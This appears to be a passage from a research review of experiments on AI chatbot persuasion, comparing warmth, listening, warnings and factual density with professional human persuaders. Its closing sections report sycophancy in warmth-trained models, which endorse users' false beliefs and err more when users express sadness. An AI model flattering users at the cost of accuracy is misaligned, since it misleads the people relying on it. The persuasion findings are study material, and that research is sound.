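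Cao, Laabadli and colleagues (2026) interviewed 21 American chatbot users for *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes*. Most said that an AI cannot share their feelings or care about them, but its detailed understanding of their situation still led them to reveal more than they otherwise would have. All 21 had already perceived empathy in a chatbot, so the interviews don't show how common this is.

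In *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* (Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht, 2026), participants imagined a series of situations, such as a father's death, and chose a human or an AI reply to each. They chose the human 57 to 62 per cent of the time. But the AI's replies, which were labelled as AI, made them feel more heard. The difference was 0.84 points on a seven-point scale when student assistants had written the human replies, and 0.21 points when earlier researchers had selected the human replies for quality, some of them written by trained crisis responders. Participants rated only the source they had chosen, which may have raised the AI's ratings if they chose it for the situations that suited it.

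None of these studies included an attempt to persuade. They show that an AI can make people feel heard without pretending to be human, but people may respond differently to a chatbot that is also trying to change their minds.

### Receptive and unreceptive opponents

Hruschka and Appel (2026) varied a chatbot's conversational receptiveness in *Reducing Political Polarization Through Conversations with Artificial Intelligence*. Receptive wording signals willingness to engage with an opposing view, for example by acknowledging a point or hedging a claim.

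American participants rated their positions on aid to Ukraine, the budget deficit, gun regulation and energy policy. The researchers asked each person to explain their most extreme position in at least three sentences. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, then argued against that position, and participants had to send it at least six messages. The first experiment had 508 participants, all Democrats or Republicans. The second had 527 participants who resembled the American population in age, gender and race.

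One version of the chatbot argued bluntly and avoided receptive wording. Another used receptive wording and ended every message with a question or a similar sign of active listening. To someone who opposes all new gun laws, this second version might acknowledge that people want to protect their families, suggest that background checks could be compatible with that, and ask what worries them most. A control group had a pleasant chat with an AI about firefighters. All participants knew they were talking to an AI.

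In the second experiment, participants rated the receptive chatbot's listening 3.5 standard deviations higher than the blunt one's. The corresponding gap between good and moderate listeners in the Zoom conversations about Sudanese migrants was 1.08 standard deviations. If listening makes arguments more persuasive, a contrast this large should have given the experiment a good chance of detecting the effect.

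Arguing receptively rather than bluntly made no detectable difference to people's views on the issue. Hruschka and Appel measured how far each person was from the middle of the scale, and most had started close to an extreme. Compared with the firefighter chat, arguing receptively reduced that distance by *d* = 0.27 and arguing bluntly by 0.28. Since the chatbot always argued against the participant's side, moving towards the middle meant moving towards the chatbot's position. The groups did not differ significantly in the first experiment alone, so the evidence that arguing worked at all depends on combining the two experiments.

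The estimated difference between the two manners was 0.04 standard deviations, but it is unclear which chatbot was slightly ahead. The paper prints the estimate as −0.04 but gives a confidence interval from −0.12 to 0.20, which is centred on +0.04. Depending on which sign is correct, the data are compatible with a benefit from receptiveness of up to 0.12 or up to 0.20 standard deviations. The larger figure is about 70 per cent of the effect of arguing.

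The model also wrote its own counterarguments, so the blunt version may have asked fewer questions and used the space to give more reasons, as with the prompts in the *Science* study. That could have hidden a benefit of listening.

The chatbot's manner affected how participants felt about people who disagreed with them on the issue. Hruschka and Appel asked participants to rate such a person from cold to warm. Those who had talked to the receptive, listening chatbot gave warmer ratings than those who had talked to the blunt one (*d* = 0.55), but the difference from the control group was smaller (*d* = 0.23). More than half of the gap between the two chatbots therefore came from the blunt one making people colder. On a second measure, which asked about traits such as whether the person was mean, intelligent or open-minded, the receptive chatbot led to better ratings than both the blunt chatbot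 and the control (*d* = 0.31 for each), so the blunt one did no apparent harm on that measure.

A third version, used only in the first experiment, had the receptive wording but not the active listening. People who talked to it felt no warmer towards their opponents than people who had the firefighter chat, but much warmer than people who talked to the blunt chatbot. Polite wording alone may mostly keep a chatbot from making those feelings worse.

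The receptive, listening chatbot also increased intellectual humility, meaning people's readiness to accept that their view might be wrong (*d* = 0.26). Humbler participants had moderated their views more, and Hruschka and Appel conclude that humility accounted for part of the effect on views about the issue. This can be reconciled with the finding that the two manners moderated views equally, because any effect through humility would be too small for these experiments to detect. The correlation between humility and moderation was only 0.18. Even if it were entirely causal, a rise of 0.26 in humility would moderate views by about 0.26 × 0.18, or 0.05 standard deviations. Some of the correlation may also arise because moderating their views made participants humbler.

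The receptive chatbot's largest effect was on participants' willingness to talk to it again, which was far higher than for the blunt chatbot (*d* = 1.35). Participants who had talked to the receptive chatbot were also somewhat more willing to talk to a human who disagreed with them (*d* = 0.29), and they used more receptive language during the chat. But when the researchers then asked them to respond to another participant's opinion on a different subject, they wrote no more receptively than anyone else. The researchers measured willingness only immediately after the chat, so it is unknown whether anyone went on to have these conversations.

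The pattern is close to that in the experiment with human canvassers, whose listening also improved people's impressions without making a story more persuasive.

### A warm tone around the same arguments

Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026), in *Personalized to Persuade*, kept the content from drifting by writing the arguments in advance. They invented a city, Harborview, that plans to build a flood barrier. In the scenario, experts had assessed the project's risks and recommended setting money aside for them, at the expense of other public services. The 407 British participants read the assessment, decided whether to approve the budget, and rated their confidence in the experts from 0 to 100. An assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-5.4 then gave everyone the same arguments that the experts had exaggerated the risks. Participants decided again and gave a new rating.

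The researchers independently varied the assistants' warmth and their use of contextualisation, which means framing a message in terms of the recipient's background. A warm assistant opened with a greeting that praised the question and added emojis, while a neutral one did neither. With contextualisation, a nurse might read that sensors track the water much as monitors track a patient. The table shows how many points of confidence in the experts each group lost.

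| Average fall in confidence | Neutral tone | Warm tone |
|---|---|---|
| No reference to the participant's background | 11.5 | 4.0 |
| Explanations based on the participant's background | 4.4 | 8.2 |

The plain, neutral assistant produced the largest fall in confidence. Adding either warmth or contextualisation alone made the fall more than seven points smaller, but adding both removed most of that difference. This is a crossover interaction, in which the effect of warmth changes direction depending on the other factor. After adjustment for participants' characteristics, warmth reduced the fall by 7.7 points without contextualisation and increased it by 4.0 points with contextualisation, though the increase could be chance. Averaged over both cases, warmth had no detectable effect (−1.9 points, with a confidence interval from −6.5 to 2.8).

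Yazan and colleagues suggest that emojis made the assistant look less competent on a serious subject, and that references to someone's job seem natural from a friendly assistant but odd from an impersonal one. They tested neither idea. They did rule out answer length as an explanation for the crossover, because contextualised answers were longer by the same amount, about 21 words, in both tones.

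The crossover needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it. The researchers calculated that the study had an 80 per cent chance of detecting a standardised interaction of 0.24 or more, and the one they found was 0.20. When a study is too small to detect an effect reliably, the estimates that reach significance are usually exaggerated. It is safer to conclude that this kind of warmth did not help on average.

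The warmth was also superficial, since a compliment and an emoji don't express interest in what someone thinks, and the researchers did not tell the assistant what the participant had decided. Participants rated even the neutral assistants above the midpoint for warmth. Asking a model to add a few friendly touches also changes it less than training it to be warm throughout.

Neither factor detectably changed what people decided. Of those who first approved the budget, 54 to 60 per cent in each group rejected it after talking to the assistant, which Yazan and colleagues call reliance on the AI. Only 11 of the 116 people who first rejected the budget switched to approving it, so the assistant probably caused most of the switches to rejection. Either factor may still have had an effect. A yes-or-no decision is a coarse measure, and with about 70 initial approvers in each group, a comparison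 of two groups could easily miss a difference of ten percentage points.

The researchers had expected warmth and contextualisation to work by building trust. They measured emotional trust (feeling comfortable relying on the assistant) and competent trust (believing it honest and unbiased). Neither warmth nor contextualisation detectably changed either kind of trust, so a statistical test found almost no effect running through trust. Participants rated their trust after deciding, so even a positive result would have been weak evidence that trust was the mechanism.

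Trust may depend more on a chatbot's competence than on its warmth. Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions*, had 115 people chat with versions of Google's Gemini 2.0. For about half of them, the researchers varied the model's warmth and competence over three levels. Raising competence from the lowest level to the highest increased trust by 2.3 points on a seven-point scale. The same change in warmth increased it by 0.6, though warmth did more than competence to make the model seem human. The researchers did not measure persuasion.

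Even a change in trust may not change behaviour. In *The Bots of Persuasion*, Genç, Niforatos and colleagues (2026) assigned 360 people to one of eight charity chatbots with different personalities. The chatbot's personality did not affect donation decisions overall. People who talked to a pessimistic chatbot felt worse and found it less trustworthy and competent than people who talked to an optimistic one, yet they tended to give more. A pessimistic appeal might make a cause seem more urgent while making the chatbot less pleasant to talk to.

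### Small talk with a companion

Human canvassers and salespeople often chat briefly before making their case. Sasaki and Inaba (2025), in *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow*, tested small talk with an AI, but that AI was not the persuader.

The study recruited 480 people in Japan for text conversations in which a GPT-4.1 agent encouraged them to eat regular or balanced meals. In three of the four groups, a second agent, Yuu, joined as a fellow listener and began by raising doubts. In two of these groups, Yuu accepted the persuader's view in the third turn. One of these two groups had a five-turn chat with Yuu beforehand about exercise, sleep or cleaning, in which Yuu talked about itself and showed empathy. The third group also had this chat beforehand, but Yuu stayed unconvinced by the persuader. The fourth group talked to the persuader alone.

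Among people who saw Yuu being persuaded, those who had chatted with it first changed more, by 0.43 points on a five-point scale, but they did not consider the persuader any more persuasive. Sasaki and Inaba would have missed the benefit of the icebreaker chat if they had asked only how persuasive the agent seemed.

This is the clearest case here of small talk increasing an effect, but there are reasons for caution. The measure of change compared how people currently ate with how they said they would like to eat, mixing a habit with a wish. The icebreaker added five turns about healthy or orderly living, which could have made people want to improve themselves even without rapport. Nobody made small talk with the persuader, so the experiment does not show whether friendliness makes a persuader more effective. It suggests that people follow a companion's example more readily after getting to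 know them.

The gain was also measured against a weak comparison group. People who had Yuu there but no small talk changed slightly less than people who had no companion. The group that had chatted with Yuu and then saw it come to agree with the persuader changed about 0.27 points more than people who faced the persuader alone, a difference that was not statistically significant.

### Telling people to be wary

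Researchers can also change what people believe about a chatbot before the conversation starts, rather than how the chatbot behaves. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, recruited 2,144 Americans who held at least one view that most academic economists reject, for example that rent control is beneficial or that tax cuts pay for themselves. Over three rounds of conversation, ChatGPT tried to talk each participant out of one such view.

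Beforehand, some participants read that ChatGPT's training data favoured sources from the party they opposed. A stronger version of this message added a photograph of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, with a politician from that party. Agreement with the mistaken view fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4 among participants who saw no message, and by 0.86 points, or 28 per cent less, among those who saw the stronger one. In the first group, 34 per cent abandoned the view completely, compared with 22 per cent in the second.

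Participants who had read the strong message wrote more than the others and argued back more, so they had not stopped paying attention. Nonjudgmental listening is supposed to reduce this defensiveness, so a receptive chatbot might have recovered some of the lost persuasive effect. However, DiGiuseppe and Robison did not vary the chatbot's manner.

Warnings about AI persuasion can work without mentioning party politics. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) told some of their 3,208 American participants that models can be instructed to persuade or manipulate and may present information selectively. GPT-4.1 then argued about housing in the first experiment, and xAI's Grok 4.5 argued about one of fifteen political topics in the second. The warnings reduced the change in participants' attitudes by 48 per cent on average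 (confidence interval 37 to 60 per cent). In the second experiment, also telling participants which side the model would take had no detectable further effect.

DiGiuseppe and Robison also tested a general message that described bias in language models without naming a party. The partisan messages reduced persuasion significantly more than the general one. The two studies' results on general warnings probably differ because of the wording. DiGiuseppe and Robison's message added the reassurance that AI companies try to correct the bias, whereas Orchinik and Rand's described a model with a motive to mislead.

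The percentages are less exact than they look, because neither study had a group without a persuasive conversation. DiGiuseppe and Robison selected people who agreed with a mistaken view, and such answers tend to move toward the average when researchers ask again. If some of the 1.20-point fall would have happened without the conversation, the message removed more than 28 per cent of ChatGPT's real effect. The comparison between people who did and did not see a message is still valid, because the researchers assigned the messages at random.

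### Whether a bad impression subtracts more than a good one adds

Warnings removed between a quarter and a half of the attitude change, while friendliness from the chatbot never clearly added any. This doesn't show that bad impressions matter more than good ones, because a warning that a chatbot may be hiding half the evidence gives people a reason to discount what it tells them, whereas a compliment gives them no reason to believe it.

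The blunt chatbot is a better test of how a bad impression affects persuasion, because its makers changed its manner and gave nobody a reason to distrust its facts. People thought it was a terrible listener and did not want to talk to it again, but it changed their views about as much as the receptive one did, so being disliked seems to have had little effect on how persuasive it was. Suspicion about a persuader's motives is more likely to reduce persuasion, and even a pleasant chatbot can arouse it.

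Yuu's influence was similar in size in both directions. When Yuu remained unconvinced after the small talk, participants changed 0.36 points less than they did with the persuader alone, and when it was persuaded, they changed 0.27 points more. Only the decrease was statistically significant, but the two effects are too close in size to show that one is larger.

The best evidence for an asymmetry between adding and removing warmth concerns trust. In the experiment by Kadambi and colleagues, raising the model's warmth from minimal to medium increased trust by 0.54 points, and raising it from medium to maximal added 0.06. The gains from competence also shrank, from 1.97 points to 0.34. Most chatbots are already fairly friendly, so a campaign may gain little trust by making one friendlier but could lose some by making it curt. It is unknown whether persuasion follows the same pattern.

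A fair comparison would need positive, neutral and negative versions of the same feature. For instance, DiGiuseppe and Robison could have told another group that ChatGPT leaned towards their own party, and compared the gain with the loss. Researchers could also warn half the people who talk to a warm chatbot, and half of those who talk to a neutral one, that it is trying to persuade them. If people who know they are being persuaded see warmth as a tactic, the warning should reduce the warm chatbot's effect more than the neutral one's.

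Hruschka and Appel may also have understated how much a bad manner reduces persuasion in ordinary use, because their participants had to send six messages, while a voter can leave at any time.

The table compares the experiments that measured an attitude or a decision.

| Experiment | What the researchers varied | People | Effect on attitude or decision | Effect on the relationship |
|---|---|---|---|---|
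| Hruschka and Appel | Receptive wording and active listening, compared with bluntness | 1,035 | No detectable difference | Warmer towards opponents (*d* = 0.31 and 0.55); more willing to talk again to the chatbot (1.35) and to human opponents (0.29) |
| Yazan and colleagues | Praise and emojis, compared with a neutral tone | 407 | 7.7 points less persuasive without contextualisation; no significant difference with it; decisions unchanged | No detectable change in trust |
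| Genç and colleagues | Pessimism, compared with optimism | 360 | Tended to donate more | Less trust in the chatbot |
| Sasaki and Inaba | Small talk with a companion who is later persuaded | 480 | 0.43 points more change on a five-point scale | Persuader seemed no more persuasive; rapport not reported |
| DiGiuseppe and Robison | Message that ChatGPT is biased against the person's party | 2,144 | 28 per cent less change | Less willing to repeat the exercise (*d* = −0.20) |
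| Orchinik and Rand | Warning that models can be told to persuade | 3,208 | 48 per cent less change | No significant change in general trust in AI |

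## AI against professional canvassers and debaters

In four experiments with 6,923 participants, language models were more persuasive than ordinary people, champion debaters and professional canvassers (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026, *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans*). Making a chatbot friendlier has rarely made it more persuasive, but people who persuade for a living may be better at building rapport than any chatbot, which should give them an advantage if rapport matters.

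### The human persuaders

In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with one of ten British policies, such as keeping the monarchy or raising the state pension age. They then had a typed conversation with a person or an AI, without being told which, and answered the same questions again. The two sides took turns for up to ten rounds, and the median conversation lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with GPT-4o about something unrelated to politics.

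The researchers used models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, all with the information prompt that had done best in the 2025 comparison of eight prompts. The models were therefore trying to persuade with facts, and had not been told to listen first.

The human persuaders competed under favorable conditions. The debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They voted on which policies everyone would argue about, and the researchers paid them for about eight hours of preparation. Another group were the top performers in a four-round persuasion tournament that began with 1,154 ordinary people. The canvassers came from a British fundraising company, had held a median of about 10,000 conversations, and received the list of policies a week in advance. The top prize for each of these groups was £1,000.

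| Persuaders | Number | Persuasive effect (pp) | AI's lead (pp) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers from the tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI's effect was about 13 points. Its lead over the coached debaters was measured only in the experiment that included them, where the AI did slightly better than its overall average.

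The debaters were coached in two four-hour sessions with a tool that let them argue against the AI that had beaten them. It also showed them how far each of their earlier conversations had shifted the other person's views, and what the AI would have said in their place. Afterwards they wrote longer messages and made 54 per cent more factual claims, but their persuasive effect rose by only about one point, which could be due to chance.

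Of all these groups, the canvassers depend most on getting along with strangers. They did about as well as the amateurs from the tournament, and their estimated effect was slightly smaller than that of the debaters, who train to win arguments, though that difference could be chance. If the canvassers had a talent for rapport, it gave them no visible advantage here. However, their long experience was in fundraising, which is different from training in deep canvassing.

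### Typing to strangers

Canvassers can't use many of their skills in a typed chat, including tone of voice, eye contact and noticing when someone has lost interest. Typing also slows people down. To keep AI-written text out of the human conversations, the researchers disabled copying and pasting, and the human persuaders could not start typing until their partner had replied. Someone who can talk quickly and charmingly may be no better than average under these conditions.

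Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge this, but point to two results suggesting that speech might not change much. Santoro and colleagues found that good listening over video did not make a story more persuasive, and earlier research found that political videos persuaded people only slightly more than the same messages in text. But none of this research compared a person with an AI in spoken conversation, so the AI's lead may be larger or smaller in speech.

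The persuaders were also strangers to the people they talked to. A friend, a doctor or a union representative may have rapport that nobody can build in 14 minutes, so the AI's lead over strangers may not extend to people the listener already trusts.

Finally, the participants were paid volunteers. The AI's replies averaged 294 words, and someone earning about £12 an hour has a reason to read them. A voter who receives the same reply by text message may delete it. If listening helps keep people talking, this experiment, like the one with video calls, would therefore miss most of that benefit.

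### What the human persuaders relied on

The human persuaders differed from the AI in method as well as speed. In 71 per cent of their conversations, they said they had relied more on stories, values or reflective listening than on facts, but these conversations were no more persuasive than the others.

This is fairly weak evidence against the idea that a persuader's manner makes them more persuasive. The persuaders chose their own approach, and they may have switched from statistics to listening when a participant was hostile, which would make listening look less effective than it is. The category also combines listening with stories and appeals to values, so a benefit from one could hide a negative effect of another.

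Differences between individual persuaders provide a little more evidence. Some must have been warmer than others, so if warmth mattered a great deal, persuasiveness should have varied widely within each group. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that persuaders within a group typically differed by less than one point. The best individual estimate, for a coached debater, was 9.9 points, four points below the AI's average. But the debaters had only about 18 conversations each before the coaching, too few to measure one person's ability precisely, and some differences in warmth may not have come across in text.

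### Slowing the AI down

The AI wrote far more than the debaters could in the same time. Before coaching, debaters averaged 54 words per reply and took about a minute and a half to write each one, whereas the AI produced its 294 words almost at once. In the second experiment, the researchers made some of the models write messages of about 51 words and wait an average of 92 seconds before sending them.

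These limits reduced the AI's effect by 4.2 points (confidence interval 2.8 to 5.5), making it about as persuasive as the coached debaters. The full-speed AI made about 37 fact-checkable claims per conversation, and the slowed AI made about 12. Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that the AI's advantage comes mainly from how much information it can deliver.

When the AI was slower and briefer, people's ratings of the strength of its arguments and of how much they had learned each fell by about 11.8 points out of 100. Ratings of feeling understood fell by 6.8 points and enjoyment by 6.4. The researchers treat the larger drops in the first two ratings as support for their explanation.

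But perceived understanding fell too, by nearly seven points, which is not trivial. A 51-word message leaves little room to acknowledge what someone has said before answering it, and a partner who takes 92 seconds to reply may seem inattentive. If feeling understood makes people easier to persuade, this fall could have caused some of the 4.2-point loss. The sizes of the drops don't show whether it did, because a small change in one feeling may affect attitudes more than a large change in another. People may also have rated their partner lower on everything because they were less persuaded.

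One rating moved the other way, with people finding the slowed AI 7.5 points more human even though it persuaded them less. Any benefit from seeming more human was too small to make up for the shorter messages.

### How well the number of facts fits

The strongest-looking evidence for the information explanation is a correlation. Across the first two experiments, the average number of claims in each condition accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in persuasive effects (R² = 0.89). When Hackenburg and colleagues adjusted for the number of claims, they found no clear difference in persuasiveness between humans and AI.

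The 89 per cent figure is based on only 13 averages, each for one group of humans or one version of the AI. If those were 13 independent observations, the data would be compatible with anything from about 67 to 97 per cent. As in the 2025 comparison, conditions with more claims also differed in other ways, which is a bigger problem. They had more words, and probably more reasons and examples, which might fit the results nearly as well. The fit was just as close among humans alone, but it was based on only four averages.

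The slowed AI also fits the explanation less well than the overall correlation suggests. After coaching, the debaters made between four and five claims per conversation, judging by the reported increase, while the slowed AI made about 12. Going from 12 claims to 37 added 4.2 points. If the same proportional increase has a similar effect at the lower end of the range, the slowed AI should have beaten the coached debaters by more than three points. The smaller effect estimated from all groups would still predict a lead of about two points. But they tied, and the confidence interval rules out a lead for the slowed AI of more than 1.6 points.

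So the debaters seem to have persuaded people more with each claim. They may have chosen better claims, explained them more fully (their messages were about ten words longer), or built more rapport. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations, because no group talked to an AI that differed only in warmth.

The results by knowledge of the issue are somewhat more favourable to the information explanation. If the AI persuades by telling people things they didn't know, it should have less of an advantage with people who know the subject. Its lead was 7.0 points among people at the 25th percentile of knowledge and 5.4 points among those at the 75th. The difference is in the predicted direction, but it is small, and well-informed people may differ in other ways.

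### Removing facts and removing rapport

Two separate experiments on conspiracy theories come closer to comparing facts with rapport. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed, then had a model argue against it. Most of the evidence on rapport comes from the first experiment, which had 1,290 participants. Some talked to the standard version of the model, which was told to persuade them. Others talked to versions that were told to inform rather than persuade, to keep their replies short, or to persuade without evidence or reasoned argument.

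GPT-4o then rated the model's first message in each conversation. The rapport score covered validating the person, finding shared values and attending to the feelings behind the belief. The table gives differences from the standard version in standard deviations, and the average fall in belief on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Version of the AI | Facts and reasoning | Rapport | Fall in belief |
|---|---|---|---|
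| Standard | 0 | 0 | 10.9 |
| Told to inform | −0.17 | −1.42 | 11.6 |
| Told to be brief | −0.35 | −1.12 | 13.8 |
| Told to avoid evidence and reasoning | −1.90 | −0.03 | 3.8 |

The version of the model that kept its rapport but didn't use facts was about two-thirds less effective than the standard version. It used analogies and stories instead of evidence, and acknowledged the emotions behind the belief. The two versions that showed much less rapport but kept most of their facts were at least as effective as the standard one.

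This is the best evidence in the AI experiments that facts can produce most of the persuasive effect without much rapport, because the researchers randomly assigned the versions. Across individual conversations, rapport was also unrelated to how much beliefs changed (−0.11 points per standard deviation of rapport), although that comparison is only a correlation.

The evidence is too imprecise to show that rapport adds nothing. The difference between the informing version and the standard one could be anything from a loss of 3.7 points to a gain of 4.9, so reducing rapport might have shrunk the effect by a third without the researchers detecting it. Costello and colleagues also point out that they never made the model warmer than usual. The instruction to inform may also have changed things other than rapport, such as how pushy the model seemed.

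Chen and colleagues also object that forbidding a model to use facts may make it worse in general. If so, the loss of persuasive force exaggerates the importance of facts. This is a fair criticism of the last row of the table, but it does not apply to the two middle rows, where the model was free to use facts but had less rapport.

The second experiment, with 903 people, compared a full conversation with a single message tailored to the person's belief. The message had an estimated 79 per cent of the conversation's effect, even though it gave the model no chance to build rapport over several turns. The estimate is compatible with the message being as effective as the conversation, or about 40 per cent less effective.

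Facts may work unusually well against conspiracy theories. If someone thinks the moon landing was faked because the flag appeared to wave, evidence can address that claim directly. But someone who wants to abolish the monarchy may accept every fact a monarchist offers and still object to an unelected head of state. Rapport could matter more in disagreements like the one over the monarchy, though the results on British policies give no sign that the AI needed it there.

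### What remained months later

Deep canvassing attracted attention because its small effects lasted, possibly because of the human connection. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues invited their participants to answer the policy questions again. A median of ten months after the conversation, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' from 7.3 to 0.4.

The AI therefore kept about 15 per cent of its original effect and the humans about 5 per cent. Both remaining effects are small, and the researchers had not preregistered the follow-up, so the difference is weak evidence. But the results do not support the idea that persuasion by a human lasts longer; if anything, the estimates suggest that persuasion by the AI does.

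The AI's remaining effect is about as large as that of the full doorstep conversation about immigrants, although the doorstep surveys ended much sooner. The AI's effect was large at first and mostly disappeared, whereas the doorstep effect was small from the beginning. Nobody has tracked the effects of a fact-based AI conversation and a deep canvass on the same issue for the same length of time. Doing so would show whether listening and stories help an effect last.

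### Asking for money

Campaigns and charities usually want people to act, and changing their attitudes may not be enough. In their fourth experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues asked people to give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The human persuaders were 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a company that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity between 2016 and 2023. The AI was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, instructed to explain concretely what a donation would achieve.

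People who talked to the AI gave 14.7 percentage points more of their bonus than people who talked to a canvasser, or about 15p more each. An earlier version of the paper reported a difference of 10.8 points. In that version, the AI raised donations by 17.2 points over the control conversation, and the canvassers raised them by 6.4. The AI clearly outperformed the canvassers in both versions, on a cause that the company knew well.

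Participants also rated the AI as more empathetic and more enjoyable to talk to. This makes the result harder to interpret, because the AI was ahead in both manner and content. Its warmth might have encouraged people to give, or its facts alone might have done so.

The AI's instructions covered only the effects of a donation, yet people rated it higher than the canvassers on all seven techniques the researchers asked about, including arousing emotion and helping people plan what they would do. The model may have used all of these techniques without being told to. But the higher ratings, including those for empathy, may also be partly a result of the donation.

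The AI's advantage also did not appear to last. At the follow-up, a median of four and a half months later, participants received another £1 bonus and could again donate some of it. The researchers could no longer detect an effect of the earlier conversation on giving.

### Changing a mind and getting a signature

An earlier study suggests that what changes people's attitudes may differ from what gets them to act. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, ran two experiments with 14,779 British adults. A model tried to persuade each person to sign a real petition on a subject such as child poverty, facial recognition or the treatment of pigs. A signature counted only if the person entered a name and email address and agreed to receive emails from the organisation behind the petition.

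Compared with a neutral chat, the persuasive conversations raised the share of people who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. The second experiment also compared eight strategies. Seven used a single approach each: giving facts about the issue, explaining what individual actions could achieve, appealing to emotion, helping people make a specific plan, describing them as the kind of person who acts on their values, asking for small commitments before larger ones, or asking them to imagine regretting that they had not acted. The eighth let the model combine all of these freely.

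Facts about the issue were best or near best at increasing support for the petition, but worst at getting signatures. They still raised signing by 16.2 points, compared with 23.7 for the combined strategy and 21.2 for making a plan. All the strategies had fairly similar effects on signing, but their effects on attitudes differed much more.

Strategies that left people feeling they had learned more also tended to change their attitudes more (a correlation of 0.85), but they did not produce more signatures (−0.16).

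Hackenburg and colleagues found no correlation between a strategy's effect on attitudes and its effect on signing. The estimate was 0.18, but with only eight strategies the true figure could be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.8. The first experiment, which had 15 combinations of model and prompt, gave an estimate of 0.05. These results suggest that a strategy's success at changing attitudes is a poor guide to how many signatures it will get, but both estimates are too imprecise to show that the two effects are unrelated.

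A likely reason is that the two outcomes involve different people. The conversations changed attitudes mainly among people who did not already support the petition, but increased signing mainly among those who did. Someone who already wants to reduce child poverty has little to learn from another statistic about it. They may sign because someone has asked them to, made it easy, and got them to say they would.

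### Where rapport might still help

If facts do not explain why people act, rapport is one possible explanation. A supporter might sign partly because the conversation was pleasant and refusing would feel awkward. Rapport could then increase signatures or donations without making anyone agree more with the cause. Most experiments on listening measure only attitudes, so they would not detect this effect.

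The petition experiments neither support nor rule out this possibility, because none of the eight strategies focused on building rapport. The emotional strategy aimed to make participants empathize with the people affected by the issue, not to make them feel understood by the model. The strategy of leading someone towards a commitment began with shared values, which may create some rapport, but it also put direct pressure on the person to be consistent. The combined strategy could draw only on the other seven, so we can't infer much from its success about what listening would have added.

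People in the control group also chatted with an AI, about a subject such as recycling or antibiotics, and then had the chance to sign. This limits how much ordinary friendliness could explain, as the smartphone conversation did in the AI deep canvass. Rapport may still strengthen a request when the persuader makes one, as the congestion-charge example illustrated.

To test this, researchers would need to have a model make the same request with the same facts to everyone, but first listen attentively to half of them. They would need to count signatures separately among people who already supported the cause, since they are the most likely to sign. They would also need to check whether the extra signers were later glad they had signed, because a signature given to avoid disappointing a friendly chatbot may not reflect what the person wants.

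## Models trained to be warm, and the pull towards agreement

A persuader has to keep defending a position that the listener rejects, but people tend to find those who agree with them friendlier. In *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction*, Eder, Lechner and Jakesch (2026) had 1,000 people discuss a topic such as space exploration with OpenAI's GPT-5 for a few minutes, and randomly assigned which side the model took. People rated the model as warmer, more competent and more trustworthy when it shared their opinion. They also rated it as more persuasive, even though they already agreed with it.

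A model that learns to seem warm may also learn to agree. Researchers call a model sycophantic when it tends to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy. A sycophantic canvasser would be of little use to a campaign. If a voter claimed that immigrants pay no taxes, it would sympathise without correcting the claim. The chatbots in the persuasion experiments mostly avoided this problem because their instructions gave them a side to argue. A model trained to be a pleasant companion might be less likely to keep arguing its assigned side.

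### What warmth training does to a model's answers

For *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) collected 1,617 real conversations between people and ChatGPT. They had GPT-4o rewrite each of the 3,667 replies in a warmer style, with instructions to keep the meaning and facts the same. They then fine-tuned five models, ranging from the small Llama-8b to GPT-4o, by training them further on this small set of rewritten conversations.

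The original and warm versions answered the same questions about general knowledge, common misconceptions, medicine and conspiracy theories. The original versions got between 4 and 35 per cent wrong, depending on the model and subject. The table shows how many more errors the warm versions made.

| What the user's message contained | Extra errors by warm models (pp) |
|---|---|
| Only the question | 7.4 |
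| The question and admiration or deference | 5.2 |
| The question and sadness | 11.9 |
| The question and a false belief about the answer | 11.0 |
| The question, a false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

The abstract describes increases of 10 to 30 points, but on plain questions the average increase was below 10 points for all four subjects.

In that analysis, the warm models already made 6.8 points more errors when the user expressed no belief, so only about four points of the 11-point gap for false beliefs came from sycophancy.

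The result for sadness matters most for deep canvassing, because canvassers ask people about painful experiences. A warmth-trained model that did the same would invite people to express sadness, which is when the tested models' answers were least reliable. However, Ibrahim and colleagues tested factual questions, usually with a sentence or two of context, and did not ask the models to persuade anyone. Instructing a model to defend a position might make it give way less often.

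### Whether warmth is really the cause

Fine-tuning can damage a model whatever style it teaches, so Ibrahim and colleagues also fine-tuned three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style that was direct, concise and emotionally neutral. The cold models did about as well as the originals or better, with error rates from 3 points higher to 13 points lower. The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except that Llama-8b lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. The warm models' replies were shorter, but adjusting for length reduced their average increase in errors only from 7.4 to 7.0 points.

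The researchers also tried instructing models to be warm, which is cheaper than training them and which a campaign would be more likely to do. This also increased errors, but by a smaller amount and less consistently.

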